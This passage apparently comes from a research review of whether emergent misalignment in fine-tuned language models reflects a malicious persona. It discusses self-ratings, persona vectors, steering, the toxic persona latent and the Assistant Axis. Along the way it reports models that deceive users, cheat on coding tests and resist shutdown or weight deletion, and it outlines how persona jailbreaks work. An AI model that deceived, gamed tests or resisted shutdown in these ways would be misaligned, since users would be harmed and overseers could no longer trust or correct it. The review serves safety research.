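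The self-rating of 0.28 to 0.41 counts against the simplest version of the third reading. If the old self-description had survived intact, the rating should have stayed near 0.04. The old self-description may have survived only in part, or the rating scales may detect a change that the choice between two extreme descriptions misses.

### Nearly orthogonal directions

Weckauff and colleagues also looked in the activations for the cause of the mismatch. They subtracted average activations to find one direction for harmful answers and another for answers in which the model rated itself as misaligned. In every model, the cosine similarity of the two directions was close to 0, which means they were nearly at right angles.

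They interpret this as preliminary evidence that the models encode harmful behavior and self-assessment independently. If so, training could change one while barely affecting the other. But the directions were nearly orthogonal in the coherent-persona models too, so near-orthogonality alone can't explain why only some models had a mismatch.

The two directions also come from very different tasks, one from comparing answers to questions about topics such as discrimination and the other from comparing self-ratings that are often a single word or number. They might not line up even if the same trait affected both. Two random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal, so one would expect a similarity near 0 unless something links the two directions.

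### Why the prediction must come first

A model with a malicious persona may describe itself as malicious, or it may conceal its malice and describe itself as harmless. Because the persona can explain either answer, researchers have to commit to predicting one of them before they ask.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open villain would choose the misaligned description 90 percent of the time, a secretive villain 10 percent, and a model without a persona 50 percent. A researcher who predicts only "a malicious character", and considers the two villains equally likely, also expects the misaligned description half the time, so neither choice changes the odds of a malicious persona against no persona. If the researcher predicts a secretive villain, the aligned description multiplies the odds of that hypothesis against no persona by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and the misaligned one multiplies them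 by 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

Researchers should commit to a prediction about the model's character, based on its other behavior, before they ask it to describe itself. If the model hides vulnerabilities from users and denies them when asked, researchers have a reason to predict a secretive character. Blandfort and Pawar similarly fixed their claims using one part of the data before they looked at the part reserved for testing.

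### Self-ratings through misalignment and realignment

Vaugrante and colleagues tested whether a model's self-ratings follow its behavior as it becomes misaligned and is then realigned. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 false trivia answers or 6,000 examples of insecure code to make them misaligned, then on correct answers or secure code to realign them. Averaged over six pairs of traits, such as good and evil or honest and dishonest, self-rated misalignment rose from 0.04 to 0.53 and then fell to 0.19.

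Across all 15 model versions, self-rated harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79 with measured harmfulness. Preferences for harmful options in hypothetical scenarios correlated more strongly, at 0.90. However, these figures pool three original models, six misaligned ones and six realigned ones, so they could be high even if the more harmful of two misaligned models doesn't rate itself as worse.

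After realignment, the smaller models rated themselves as less harmful, but much of their harmful behavior remained. For models trained on trivia, average self-rated harmfulness dropped to 0.14, while measured harmfulness was still 0.43. Realignment may restore the Assistant's way of describing itself before it restores the Assistant's behavior, which would leave a mismatch similar to the one in the inverted-persona models.

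The two studies' insecure-code results agree more than the labels suggest. Vaugrante and colleagues found that misaligned models trained on insecure code rated their own harmfulness at 0.36 on average, compared with 0.62 for those trained on false trivia. The lower figure is similar to the partial rise that Weckauff and colleagues found in their inverted-persona models. If Vaugrante and colleagues had also asked their insecure-code models to choose between two descriptions, the models might have chosen the aligned one.

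Vaugrante and colleagues treat the results as evidence of behavioral self-awareness, but they acknowledge that the models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned without any introspection. Either possibility would explain why the ratings changed, and the persona hypothesis does not depend on which is right.

### Accurate self-reports from a single direction

"Behavioral self-awareness" is a model's ability to describe habits it learned from examples, without having been trained to describe them. Betley's group reported it in January 2025, a month before the paper on emergent misalignment. Their models learned to take risky gambles, write insecure code, or steer a user into saying a secret word. The models could then answer questions such as whether they preferred risk or safety.

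A mechanism much simpler than a character's self-knowledge can produce these self-descriptions. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the three experiments with a rank-1 adapter on a single layer, a very small kind of fine-tuning that can push the activations only along one line. The model trained on insecure code still described its habit correctly in 85 percent of answers. Steering the original model along a single direction worked about as well, at 87 percent, and both methods reached 100 percent for risky gambles.

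An accurate report of one trained habit therefore doesn't rule out that the change lies along a single trait dimension. The directions for risk-taking and insecure code were also largely unrelated, and steering along one produced self-aware answers about the other only 10 to 22 percent of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that models may adopt separate "self-aware personas" in different contexts. In this report's terms, each is closer to a trait that the model can report, because a persona would require the self-description to extend to traits that nobody trained.

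### Training the self-description first

Another way to test the link is to change the self-description and see whether other behavior changes with it. James Chua and colleagues (2026) did this with 600 examples in which the assistant says that it is conscious and has feelings but still calls itself an AI. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) reports that several models in that study also developed related preferences about shutdown, deletion of their weights, memory, monitoring and autonomy. Chua's group named this the "consciousness cluster".

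A character explains the cluster well, since a character who believes it is conscious has reason to care about being shut down or altered. But one broad dimension of self-preservation could also explain the cluster, as could the familiar science fiction image of the conscious machine. The result also doesn't settle whether any model is conscious, because the training changed only what the models claimed.

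Hao and Ho's experiment separates these explanations better. They trained five open models to give different answers to what "I" refers to: the model's weights, the running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues that stated what the self is and when it ends. They removed anything that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgment.

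They then proposed ending one of these five things while keeping the others. On average, each version rejected the proposal to end its own "self" more often than the original model did, by 45 percentage points for weights, 52 for the running process, 27 for the family, 8 for the goal and 24 for preferences. Resistance to the other proposals fell in 14 of the 20 combinations of version and proposal, whereas a general rise in self-preservation should have increased it.

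The versions trained to identify with their weights also responded to what a proposal implied. They approved of their own shutdown and the deletion of their weights 74 percent of the time if an identical copy would take over, but only 18 percent of the time if an unrelated model would. The original models approved 47 and 58 percent of the time. The deletion was the same in both cases, so dislike of the word "deletion" can't explain this difference.

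This is some of the best evidence that a self-description can organize other choices, but it has limits. The training data stated that the self ends only when no copy of the weights exists, so the models needed little inference to get from that statement to their choices. They also chose among labeled options in imagined scenarios, and a model that objects to deletion in an imagined scenario may do nothing to prevent a real one.

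The effect on harmful behavior is less clear. When Weckauff and colleagues added the consciousness data after harmful training, both harmful answers and self-rated misalignment fell. When they added it before, self-rated misalignment rose and the rate of harmful answers barely changed. Data in which the assistant denied being conscious reduced harmful answers about as much as data in which it claimed to be conscious. Both datasets show an AI assistant calmly discussing its own nature, and that alone may have strengthened the original Assistant persona.

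Tagade and colleagues found a stronger effect with GPT-4.1. They took a version that had become misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, collected its statements about itself, and fine-tuned the original model on them. The resulting model was slightly more misaligned overall than the one that wrote the statements, while statements from the original GPT-4.1 had no similar effect. The misalignment may have spread through something other than what the statements said, since even neutral text can pass on the traits of the model that wrote it. Researchers could test this by training another copy of the original model on the misaligned model's answers about neutral subjects, such as cooking or geography.

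## Changing one thing inside the model and seeing which traits move

In steering, researchers change one direction in the model's activations and measure how each trait changes. This tests causes more directly than questions about the self do. A direction that moves a whole cluster of traits may select a character, or it may be a single broad feature, such as one for harmfulness. To tell the difference, researchers have to look at which traits move, by how much and in which situations.

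### What makes an intervention informative

The list of changes in every trait is the intervention's profile. If a direction acts through one broad feature, the change in trait i is α × wᵢ, as before. If it makes a malicious character more likely by Δp, the change is

Δp × (mᵢ − aᵢ),

where mᵢ and aᵢ are the malicious character's and the Assistant's averages. In both cases one number multiplies a fixed list, so a profile from a single situation fits either explanation.

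A second direction adds information if it changes the traits in different proportions. Suppose one direction raises hostility by 20 points and factual errors by 0, while another raises hostility by 10 points and factual errors by 30. Neither a single feature nor a single malicious character can produce both profiles, so the model must have at least two features or two characters that steering can reach.

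*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) proposes a score that accounts for changes in traits that should stay the same. A judge compares steered and unsteered answers, and the target effect is the share of comparisons in which the steered answer emphasizes the target trait more. Spillover is the average of the same figure over the other traits. The net steering effect is the target effect minus spillover, so a value of 0 means that steering raises the target no more than the other traits on average. For a persona test, the average leaves out too much detail, because spillover of 50 percent could mean that no other trait changed, or that half of them always rose and the other half always fell.

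Even if adding a direction causes misalignment, fine-tuning may have caused it by a different route. If removing the direction from the fine-tuned model restores its original behavior, the direction probably matters in that model too. Researchers should apply the same removal to a control fine-tune, because an intervention that makes every answer bland would also reduce misalignment.

Finally, researchers should steer at several strengths. Bas and Novak (*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors and found that trait scores typically rose, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped throughout. If a trait seems not to move under strong steering, the text may therefore just be too incoherent to show the change. At strengths that leave the text coherent, individual answers can show whether the model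 changes gradually or switches between two states, as they can for copies saved during training.

### How researchers extract a trait direction

Most of this work follows a recipe from *Persona Vectors*, the 2025 paper in which Chen and colleagues introduced the term. For sycophancy, it works like this:

1. Researchers write one system prompt that encourages sycophancy and another that discourages it. In *PERSONA* (2026), a language model writes these prompts, along with the test questions and the scoring instructions, from a description of the trait.
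2. The model answers the same questions under both prompts. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses 20 questions per trait.
3. Researchers average the activations over all the tokens in each answer, at every layer.
4. They subtract the average for the non-sycophantic answers from the average for the sycophantic ones. The difference is the persona vector v for that layer.
5. They choose a layer. *Persona Matters* uses one about halfway through the model. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) tries many layers and keeps the one where steering raises the trait most while coherence stays at 50 or more out of 100.

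Researchers can then steer the model with v, as *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) does at every generation step. They can also measure the effect of fine-tuning by subtracting the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's and taking the dot product of the difference with v. A positive result means fine-tuning moved the model toward the trait.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), training on examples of a trait raised its expression from 4–34 percent in the original models to 89–100 percent. Preventative steering adds the persona vector during fine-tuning, so the weights need to change less to fit the data. This only partly suppressed the trait. It also mostly improved safety, with the exception of sycophancy in Llama. The paper suggests that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal.

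The extraction method makes this kind of entanglement likely. A prompt that asks for flattery may also make the answers longer, warmer and less likely to contain a refusal, and the vector includes every consistent difference between the two sets of answers. If steering with the vector changes five traits, the cause may be the prompts researchers used to extract it rather than a character that links those traits.

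The vector also depends on the kind of text used to extract it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors from descriptions, dialogue and narration, and found cosine similarities below 0.5 between the methods. In the open model Apertus-8B, vectors from dialogue had an average steering effect of 18.6 on dialogue prompts but 5.3 on narration prompts, with wide variation. Researchers should repeat an intervention with a vector from a different kind of text before attributing the resulting pattern of shifts to the trait.

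### How the toxic persona latent was found

Researchers have to choose a trait before they can extract a persona vector. Wang and colleagues instead looked for whatever fine-tuning had changed in GPT-4o. They compared the activity of the model's SAE latents on the 44 misalignment prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 whose activity rose most. They then steered the original model along each of these and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. After adjusting the steering strength for each one, they narrowed the 40 to ten.

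The toxic persona latent ranks tenth by average increase in activity across nine misaligned models. None of the nine latents ranked above it is among the final ten, so a large change in activity is a poor guide to what causes the behavior.

Steering the original GPT-4o by adding the latent's direction caused misalignment, and subtracting the direction from misaligned models reduced their misalignment but did not always eliminate it. When a user offered to grant one wish, the steered GPT-4o asked for unlimited control over the lives of all people. When asked to design a religion, it described one founded on power over others. Wang and colleagues compare the style to a comically evil character's. OpenAI acknowledges that steering with a single vector can feel like a "blunt instrument", because some steered answers are incoherent or end abruptly.

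These results show that the latent can cause misalignment, but they are weaker evidence about whether it represents a character. Wang and colleagues chose the ten latents because they raised the misalignment score, so any harmfulness feature could have been chosen too. A character explains the theme of domination across unrelated questions better than a general decline in quality does, but a broad feature for domination would also produce it.

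The prompts that activate the latent provide better evidence. Jailbreaks are prompts that try to get past a model's safety training, and some tell the model to become a character without rules. Wang and colleagues measured the latent's peak activity on these persona jailbreaks, on other jailbreaks and on ordinary requests. A randomly chosen persona jailbreak activated the latent more than an ordinary request 96 percent of the time, and more than another kind of jailbreak 93 percent of the time.

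If the latent responded only to harmful requests, the second figure should have been much closer to 50 percent, so the latent seems to track something about who is speaking. But the judge counted only "atypical and transgressive" characters as jailbreak personas, so the latent may track first-person transgressive speech. Researchers could test this with prompts that describe a cruel character in the third person and prompts that ask the model to play a kind character.

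Wang and colleagues also explain why fine-tuning might increase the latent's activity. Steering the original model toward the latent made every set of incorrect advice easier to predict and almost every set of correct advice harder. Training can therefore fit the bad advice better by making the latent more active. The persona selection model predicts this result, since a toxic character is more likely than a helpful one to give bad advice. But a feature for harmful text would reduce the prediction error in the same way.

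The latent can also be active without visible misalignment. Its activity rose when only 5 percent of the training examples contained insecure code or bad health advice, although the misalignment score was still 0. It was also more active in the model that learned to cheat on coding tests, which scored 0 on the main evaluation but deceived users. The latent is therefore useful as an early warning, but a rise in its activity is not enough to show that the model has taken on a new character.

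### Latents with different profiles

The nine other latents are harder to reconcile with a single evil persona. Several involve sarcasm, and Wang and colleagues named others for understatement, scathing reviews, conflict in fiction and first-person narrative. The latents' directions were more similar to one another than those of random latents, but not equivalent.

The comparison of profiles used a wider set of prompts covering several kinds of misbehavior. Steering toward the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors. Steering toward a latent for sarcasm and satire increased factual errors. Another latent, for sarcasm in fiction, had the strongest effect on how often answers were satirical or absurd. These profiles are not proportional to one another, so a single harmfulness feature can't explain all three.

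The traits that change with the toxic persona latent fit a malicious character, who may recommend a crime while getting the facts right. However, Wang and colleagues reported this pattern after seeing it rather than predicting it, and a narrower feature for crime and cruelty would also leave factual accuracy unchanged.

A change of style could plausibly explain the effects of the sarcasm latents. Wang and colleagues argue that the three main ones relate to acting as a sarcastic character, because they activate strongly on instructions to be sarcastic. But their judge, which had a separate category for satirical answers, was told not to use it for harmful content, even when the model seemed to be joking. A sarcastic recommendation to rob a bank would therefore count as misaligned. Rewriting the steered answers in neutral prose would not fully solve this problem, because it would turn the joke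 into sincere advice. Researchers could instead ask the steered model to choose between two actions and carry one out.

No fine-tuned model had the same profile as any one latent. The insecure-code model was more likely than the others to express a desire for control or to suggest violating someone's privacy, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Training on obviously wrong advice produced more absurd answers than training on subtly wrong advice and activated the latent for sarcasm in fiction more strongly.

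If fine-tuning had only turned up the toxic persona latent, the models should have shared its profile. The differences between them suggest that each dataset activates its own mixture of latents. That mixture could produce a distinct character, such as a sarcastic villain, or only a collection of separate tendencies. Steering a single latent can have a large effect in other models too. Vetter and colleagues raised misalignment to as much as 62 percent in aligned models by steering single features.

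### One misalignment direction in several models

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converged on the same linear representation of general misalignment, and that this representation could be used to control misaligned behavior. This is good evidence against each dataset having caused an unrelated set of changes.

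They also showed that a model can learn the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned if training includes a KL divergence loss, a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from a reference. Without the penalty, the models became broadly misaligned, and Soligo and colleagues found measurable reasons for this. General misalignment fit the training data better and was more robust to perturbations, and its direction had more influence on the model's predictions for pre-training text.

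A persona would explain these advantages. Pre-training text contains many characters who are harmful in general but few who give dangerous medical advice and are otherwise kind, so a model should learn the generally harmful character more easily. But pre-training could also give a model a broad harmfulness feature that is easy to amplify. The experiment explains why misalignment spreads but doesn't show whether it spreads through a persona.

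The convergence also has exceptions. Li and colleagues found that removing an insecure-code model's direction from a medical-advice model made the second model worse. Differences in the data may explain the conflicting findings. Soligo and colleagues introduced datasets that cause misalignment more consistently than earlier ones, and insecure code produced the most unusual profile in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Researchers should check that removing a shared direction works in their particular model before relying on it.

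### Five trait vectors that moved one axis

An experiment on AI agents illustrates what a single broad feature looks like. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) extracted vectors for autonomy, tool-use eagerness, persistence, risk calibration and deference from a Qwen 3.5 model. Yap then gave the model 50 tasks in which it could run code, search the web, read or write files, or ask the user for help.

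Steering toward autonomy reduced requests for help from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and increased other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. The deference vector also made the model ask less and act more, the opposite of what its name suggests. Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly affect one axis, from deferring to the user to acting independently. Someone who relied only on the vectors' names might have counted five separate traits and concluded that together they formed a personality.

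But the scoring method also favored this conclusion. Yap calculated all five scores from the same record of tool calls. A task counted toward autonomy if the model never asked the user, and toward deference if it did, so these two scores could only move in opposite directions. The experiment shows that counting trait names can overstate how many things an intervention changes, but it is weaker evidence that the model has only one underlying dimension.

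Results for the other vectors are reasons not to read too much into dose-response curves and null results. Moderate steering with the tool-use eagerness vector increased the share of tasks without any tool call from 38 to 58 percent. Stronger steering then produced 4.26 calls per task, mostly web searches, compared with 1.34 originally. Yap describes an unstable stretch of badly formatted output followed by a different pattern of tool use, which could be mistaken for a switch to a new persona.

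The risk-calibration vector predicted its trait as well as the tool-use vector did (R² of 0.795 and 0.792), but steering with it only suppressed behavior. A direction can therefore predict a trait without controlling it. Steering toward autonomy had no detectable effect when Yap applied it only while the model was writing, but it had a large effect when he also applied it while the model read the prompt. If steering fails, researchers should try it at other points before ruling out a direction.

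One shared feature also can't easily explain asymmetric spillover, as in the earlier example of narcissism and honesty. Hunter and colleagues tested how symmetric spillover is in general by predicting the effect of each trait A on each trait B from the effect of B on A. The predictions correlated with the results at only 0.18 for ordinary fine-tuning, but at 0.56 for reinforcement learning. So one shared feature may explain particular pairs of traits, but it is a poor general explanation of what fine-tuning does.

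### Comparing the profile with human personality

In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) compared the effects of steering with human trait patterns, much as Hunter and colleagues did for spillover from training. They steered each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) up and down in 13 models, and measured all five at ten steering strengths.

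Their cross-trait measure, λ, starts from correlations. When they steer trait i upward, the scores for i and another trait j have some correlation across the ten strengths, and steering i downward gives a second correlation. Mᵢⱼ is the average of the two. Then

λ = (1/5) Σᵢ [(1/4) Σ |Mᵢⱼ|],

where the inner sum runs over the four traits other than i. Values of λ included 0.4 for Qwen3-8B and 0.7 for Gemma 3 12B.

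λ is calculated from correlations, so it doesn't measure how far the other traits move, although Blas and colleagues describe it as their average movement per unit of steering. A large λ shows that the other traits moved steadily, but they may have moved only slightly. If openness rises steadily from 3 to 5 on a five-point scale while agreeableness rises steadily from 3.00 to 3.05, their correlation is 1. λ is also likely to be high because Blas and colleagues included only scores that followed a roughly straight line as steering increased (R² of at least 0.75). Any two such lines have a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value, so λ can fall below 0.5 only if steering up and steering down give opposite correlations for some pairs.

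The signs of the correlations are more informative. In people, conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism tend to go together, and so do extraversion and openness. Across the models, 46 percent of the relationships that Blas and colleagues checked matched this pattern, and no model matched all of it. Agreeableness and conscientiousness rose and fell together in 10 of the 13 models, but neuroticism and conscientiousness moved in opposite directions, as they do in people, in only one.

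The 46 percent is hard to interpret by itself. A relationship counted as a match only if all four correlations, from steering each of the two traits up and down, had the predicted sign. About 6 percent of relationships would match by chance if the signs were random and independent, but 50 percent would if all four signs always agreed with one another. The result for neuroticism and conscientiousness is clearer evidence of a difference from people. However, the scores in these sweeps came from small classifiers, which Blas and colleagues acknowledge measure behavior through style.

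Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, got a more favorable result with SAE features. They wrote pairs of opposite reactions to the same situation, found one feature for each Big Five trait, and then reworded the reactions. The conscientiousness feature was active in 347 of 500 conscientious reactions and 31 of the opposite ones. After the rewording, the figures were 349 and 20, so this feature doesn't depend on particular wording. The neuroticism feature was less robust, and the difference between its two counts fell from 274 to 151.

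Steering these features changed the model's choices in new situations. On tests of social ability, it produced benefits and drawbacks that Zhang and colleagues consider consistent with human personality research. This makes a humanlike profile weaker evidence for a persona. If one feature for agreeableness can produce humanlike benefits and drawbacks, a fine-tuned model that shows them may have changed along only one dimension. A profile unlike a human's doesn't rule out a persona, since a fictional robot or cartoon villain need not have a typical person's personality.

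### When steering fails to produce a character

Imitating a public figure is a demanding test for a single direction because it requires biographical facts and a way of speaking as well as traits. Bas and Novak compared two methods, steering and a plain instruction to play the part. The table gives the average trait scores out of 100 for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Target | Steering | Instruction in the prompt |
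|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviors | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The model could play Marie Curie when asked, so it had the necessary knowledge. Bas and Novak suggest that steering works for internal dispositions but has trouble supplying specific knowledge or a complex identity. Averaged over all behaviors, steering also reduced coherence from about 88 to 49.3 and relevance to the question from about 80 to 44.0, so some of the public-figure answers may have failed simply because the text was poor.

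This result matters for models such as the one trained on facts about Hitler. If researchers cannot reproduce that model's behavior by steering the original along one direction, the trained model may still have a persona, because a full character may need several directions or a prompt that brings in the relevant knowledge. If one direction does reproduce a whole cluster, the cluster probably consists mostly of dispositions, with little of a particular person's history. The "Assistant Axis" may be an intermediate case, a direction that affects identity without specifying who the model becomes.

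Prompts can also override steering. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters and used regression to find the direction that best predicted each trait score. The directions cleanly separated adjectives for high and low levels of each trait, and steering with them changed which statements the model chose to describe itself. But the effect was limited in open-ended answers, and extra context in the prompt easily overrode it.

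The model may infer its character from everything in the prompt, with a push along one trait being only a small part of that evidence. Or the push may have been too weak. Frising and Balcells added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, and the model produced gibberish if they made it much stronger. To test these explanations, researchers could keep the steering fixed and compare a prompt that describes a character with one that describes a landscape at equal length. If only the character description cancels the steering, then both probably affect which character the model adopts.

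### Which explanation each result favors

| Result | Favors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The toxic persona latent responds more to persona jailbreaks than to other jailbreaks | A persona | It seems to track who is speaking as well as what the user wants |
| Steering toward that latent increases illegal recommendations but not factual errors | A persona, weakly | A malicious character can be accurate, but so can a model with a narrow feature for crime |
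| Fine-tuned models match no single latent's profile | Several features or a more complex persona | Turning up one latent would have given them all its profile |
| Different fine-tunes share a misalignment direction | Neither | The direction could select a character or be a broad feature |
| Five agentic vectors move one axis | One feature | The trait names differ, but the main effect is the same |
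| Big Five steering departs from human patterns | Separate trait features, weakly | A humanlike character should have kept more of the human pattern |
| One feature gives humanlike benefits and costs | Neither | A humanlike profile does not require a whole character |
| Steering works poorly for public figures | Neither, for a given cluster | A persona may need more than one direction |
| Prompt context overrides trait steering | Neither | The prompt may set the character, or the steering may be too weak |

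The evidence for a persona comes mostly from what activates the toxic persona latent, while nearly all the evidence from steering is compatible with one or more features. This is partly because researchers usually measure trait changes on questions about harm. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses a broader design, steering vectors for 53 traits one at a time and in pairs.

For a fine-tuned model, the most useful comparison would be with the original model, steered along the direction until its overall misalignment rate is the same. Researchers could then measure both models on dozens of traits in several situations. If the steered model matches the fine-tuned one throughout, the direction is enough to describe the cluster. If the fine-tuned model also hides its mistakes when it could be caught, or describes itself consistently, and the steered model does neither, fine-tuning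 has added something the direction doesn't capture.

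## How many dimensions the shift has, and whether it is damage

If steering along one direction cannot reproduce a fine-tuned model's behavior, the change inside the model may have several dimensions. Subtracting the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's gives only one vector, so researchers need to compare many such differences, for example across roles or training datasets, to count the dimensions. They also need a map of the original model's characters to tell whether fine-tuning moved the Assistant toward another character or damaged the model's ability to keep its characters apart.

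### A map of 275 characters

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) mapped the characters of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers listed 275 roles, including reviewer, gamer, ghost and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. The model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 answers per role, and an LLM judge identified the ones in which the model played the part.

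A role vector is the average activation over all the tokens in those answers. Lu and colleagues made separate vectors for answers in which the model fully played the role and answers in which it still called itself an AI, so each model had between 377 and 463 vectors.

Lu and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the role vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on. They needed 4 components to explain 70 percent of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. So 4 to 19 numbers describe most of the differences between hundreds of characters, although each activation vector has thousands of entries. The count depends on the 70 percent cutoff and on the list of roles, which they consider incomplete. Resolution's *Thousand dimensional structure*, a research plan from 2026, suggests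 looking for about 1,000 dimensions that describe how a model's behaviors are linked.

The main component was very similar in all three models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the evaluators' end, only 0.03 away on a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1. On each of the next nine components, it was at least 0.27 from either end.

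Lu and colleagues found nearly the same components in the base version of Gemma, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 for the top three. They infer that the map probably exists before post-training. But the base model was processing answers written by the post-trained model, so some of the similarity may come from the identical text.

### What the map leaves out

In 18,777 Assistant responses to ordinary chats, the components explained only 19.4 to 33.6 percent of the variance in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest reflects the content and syntax of the responses. A low share is partly expected, since the model plays the same character in most chats. But it means that two sets of answers from the same character can have quite different average activations if they cover different topics. Researchers should therefore ask the original and fine-tuned models the same questions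 before they attribute a difference to a persona.

The map also includes style. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over all fully played roles. When they told Qwen to act as an economist and steered it away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Under stronger steering, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, theatrical prose. Roles such as bard and reviewer differ in how they speak as well as who they are, so a direction that separates them will capture both.

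But steering along the axis changes the content of the model's answers as well as their style. Lu and colleagues also tested jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona, which succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time. Steering toward the Assistant significantly reduced the harmful answers, usually because the model redirected the user to a harmless alternative.

### Points, regions and directions

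A role vector is a point on this map, and a trait is a direction in which a model can move from any point. A persona is better described as a region, because a role vector is only the average of answers that vary.

The Assistant's position also shifts within a conversation. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The Assistant stayed in its usual range when the topic was coding or writing, but moved away from it when a user discussed emotional problems or questioned the model about its own awareness. The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in the model's position.

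Their method for keeping a model in character, activation capping, treats the Assistant as a region. If v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is a threshold, the method replaces the activation h with

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0).

The formula leaves h·v unchanged if it is already above τ and otherwise raises it to exactly τ. Capping reduced harmful responses to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent without lowering performance on four capability tests.

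A model's distance from the Assistant does not show which character has replaced it. When Lu and colleagues prompted Qwen to play an angel or a demon, the two roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. If fine-tuning moves a model away from the Assistant, researchers still have to find out what it moved toward.

Lu and colleagues also doubt that a straight line can fully represent the Assistant. Some of the character may be nonlinear, or may be in the model's weights without appearing in the activations. A model's character could therefore change in ways the map doesn't show.

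### Is a persona the sum of its traits?

If traits are directions, a persona's position could be the Assistant's position plus a certain amount of each trait:

p = a + t₁v₁ + t₂v₂ + … + r.

Here a is the Assistant's role vector, each vᵢ is a trait direction, each tᵢ is the amount of that trait, and r is the remainder. If r is close to zero for every persona, then a list of trait scores captures everything in the average activations. A large r could contain an identity, specific knowledge or a trait missing from the list.

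*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with pairs of traits. The traits were eight tendencies from Carl Jung's theory of personality, such as critical logical analysis and the exploration of possibilities. The theory is controversial, and the paper uses it only as a convenient set of scores. Three small models played more than 2,100 fictional characters and filled in a questionnaire as each one.

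To find the direction u₁ for one tendency, Zai and colleagues subtracted the average activation for the 10 lowest-scoring characters from the average for the 10 highest-scoring. For a pair of tendencies, they ranked the characters by the sum of both scores and extracted a new direction, u₁₂, in the same way. They then chose the weights that brought w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ closest to u₁₂. The table gives the average length of the remaining difference over 12 pairs, where u₁₂ has length 1.

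| Model | Fitted with its own two directions | Fitted with two unrelated directions | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.35 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.19 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

Zai and colleagues call the remainders substantial, but they look smaller when squared. A remainder of 0.38 is 14 percent of the joint direction's squared length, so the two single directions account for the other 86 percent. Two unrelated directions account for about 41 percent in Llama, which suggests that all of these directions share something. The remainder also varies by pair. For introverted sensing with extroverted intuition, it was 0.60 to 0.68 in every model, or 36 to 46 percent of the squared length.

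Some of the remainder may be noise. Each direction comes from only 20 characters, and their other peculiarities also affect it, so there would be a remainder even if traits added up perfectly. But the same characters may rank highly on one score and on the sum, which would make the fit look better than it is. Researchers could estimate the noise by extracting each joint direction twice, from separate sets of characters.

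Zai and colleagues did not test whether steering with the fitted sum has the same effect as steering with the joint direction, and a pair of tendencies is much simpler than a character. Their results suggest that trait directions are a good first approximation of a persona's position. What those directions leave out probably matters more for a specific person, which would fit Bas and Novak's finding that steering was much worse than an instruction at imitating public figures.

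### Comparing shifts from different datasets

Another way to count dimensions is to fine-tune the same model on several harmful datasets and compare the resulting directions. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) did this with Qwen2.5 models. The directions for insecure code and bad medical advice overlapped but did not lie on a single axis, and those for financial and sports advice overlapped very little. The paper therefore describes the misalignment persona as a subspace with several dimensions.

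Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so even unrelated vectors can look similar. *Transplanting* corrected for this by whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. Some overlap remained, but the shared component had only a modest effect on behavior.

Nadaf found more agreement between datasets. Separately trained misaligned versions of his model shared a direction with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for his baseline. He also built a set of style directions from equally varied material. The core that his four subjects shared lay 82 percent outside that set, so style is unlikely to explain most of that core.

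Both studies used Qwen2.5 models, so the disagreement may come from how they extracted the directions. Nadaf's shared core comes from descriptions of the speaker in the original model, whereas *Transplanting* compared directions from different harmful datasets. The number of dimensions alone isn't enough to distinguish a persona from separate traits.

### Evidence that fine-tuning damages characters

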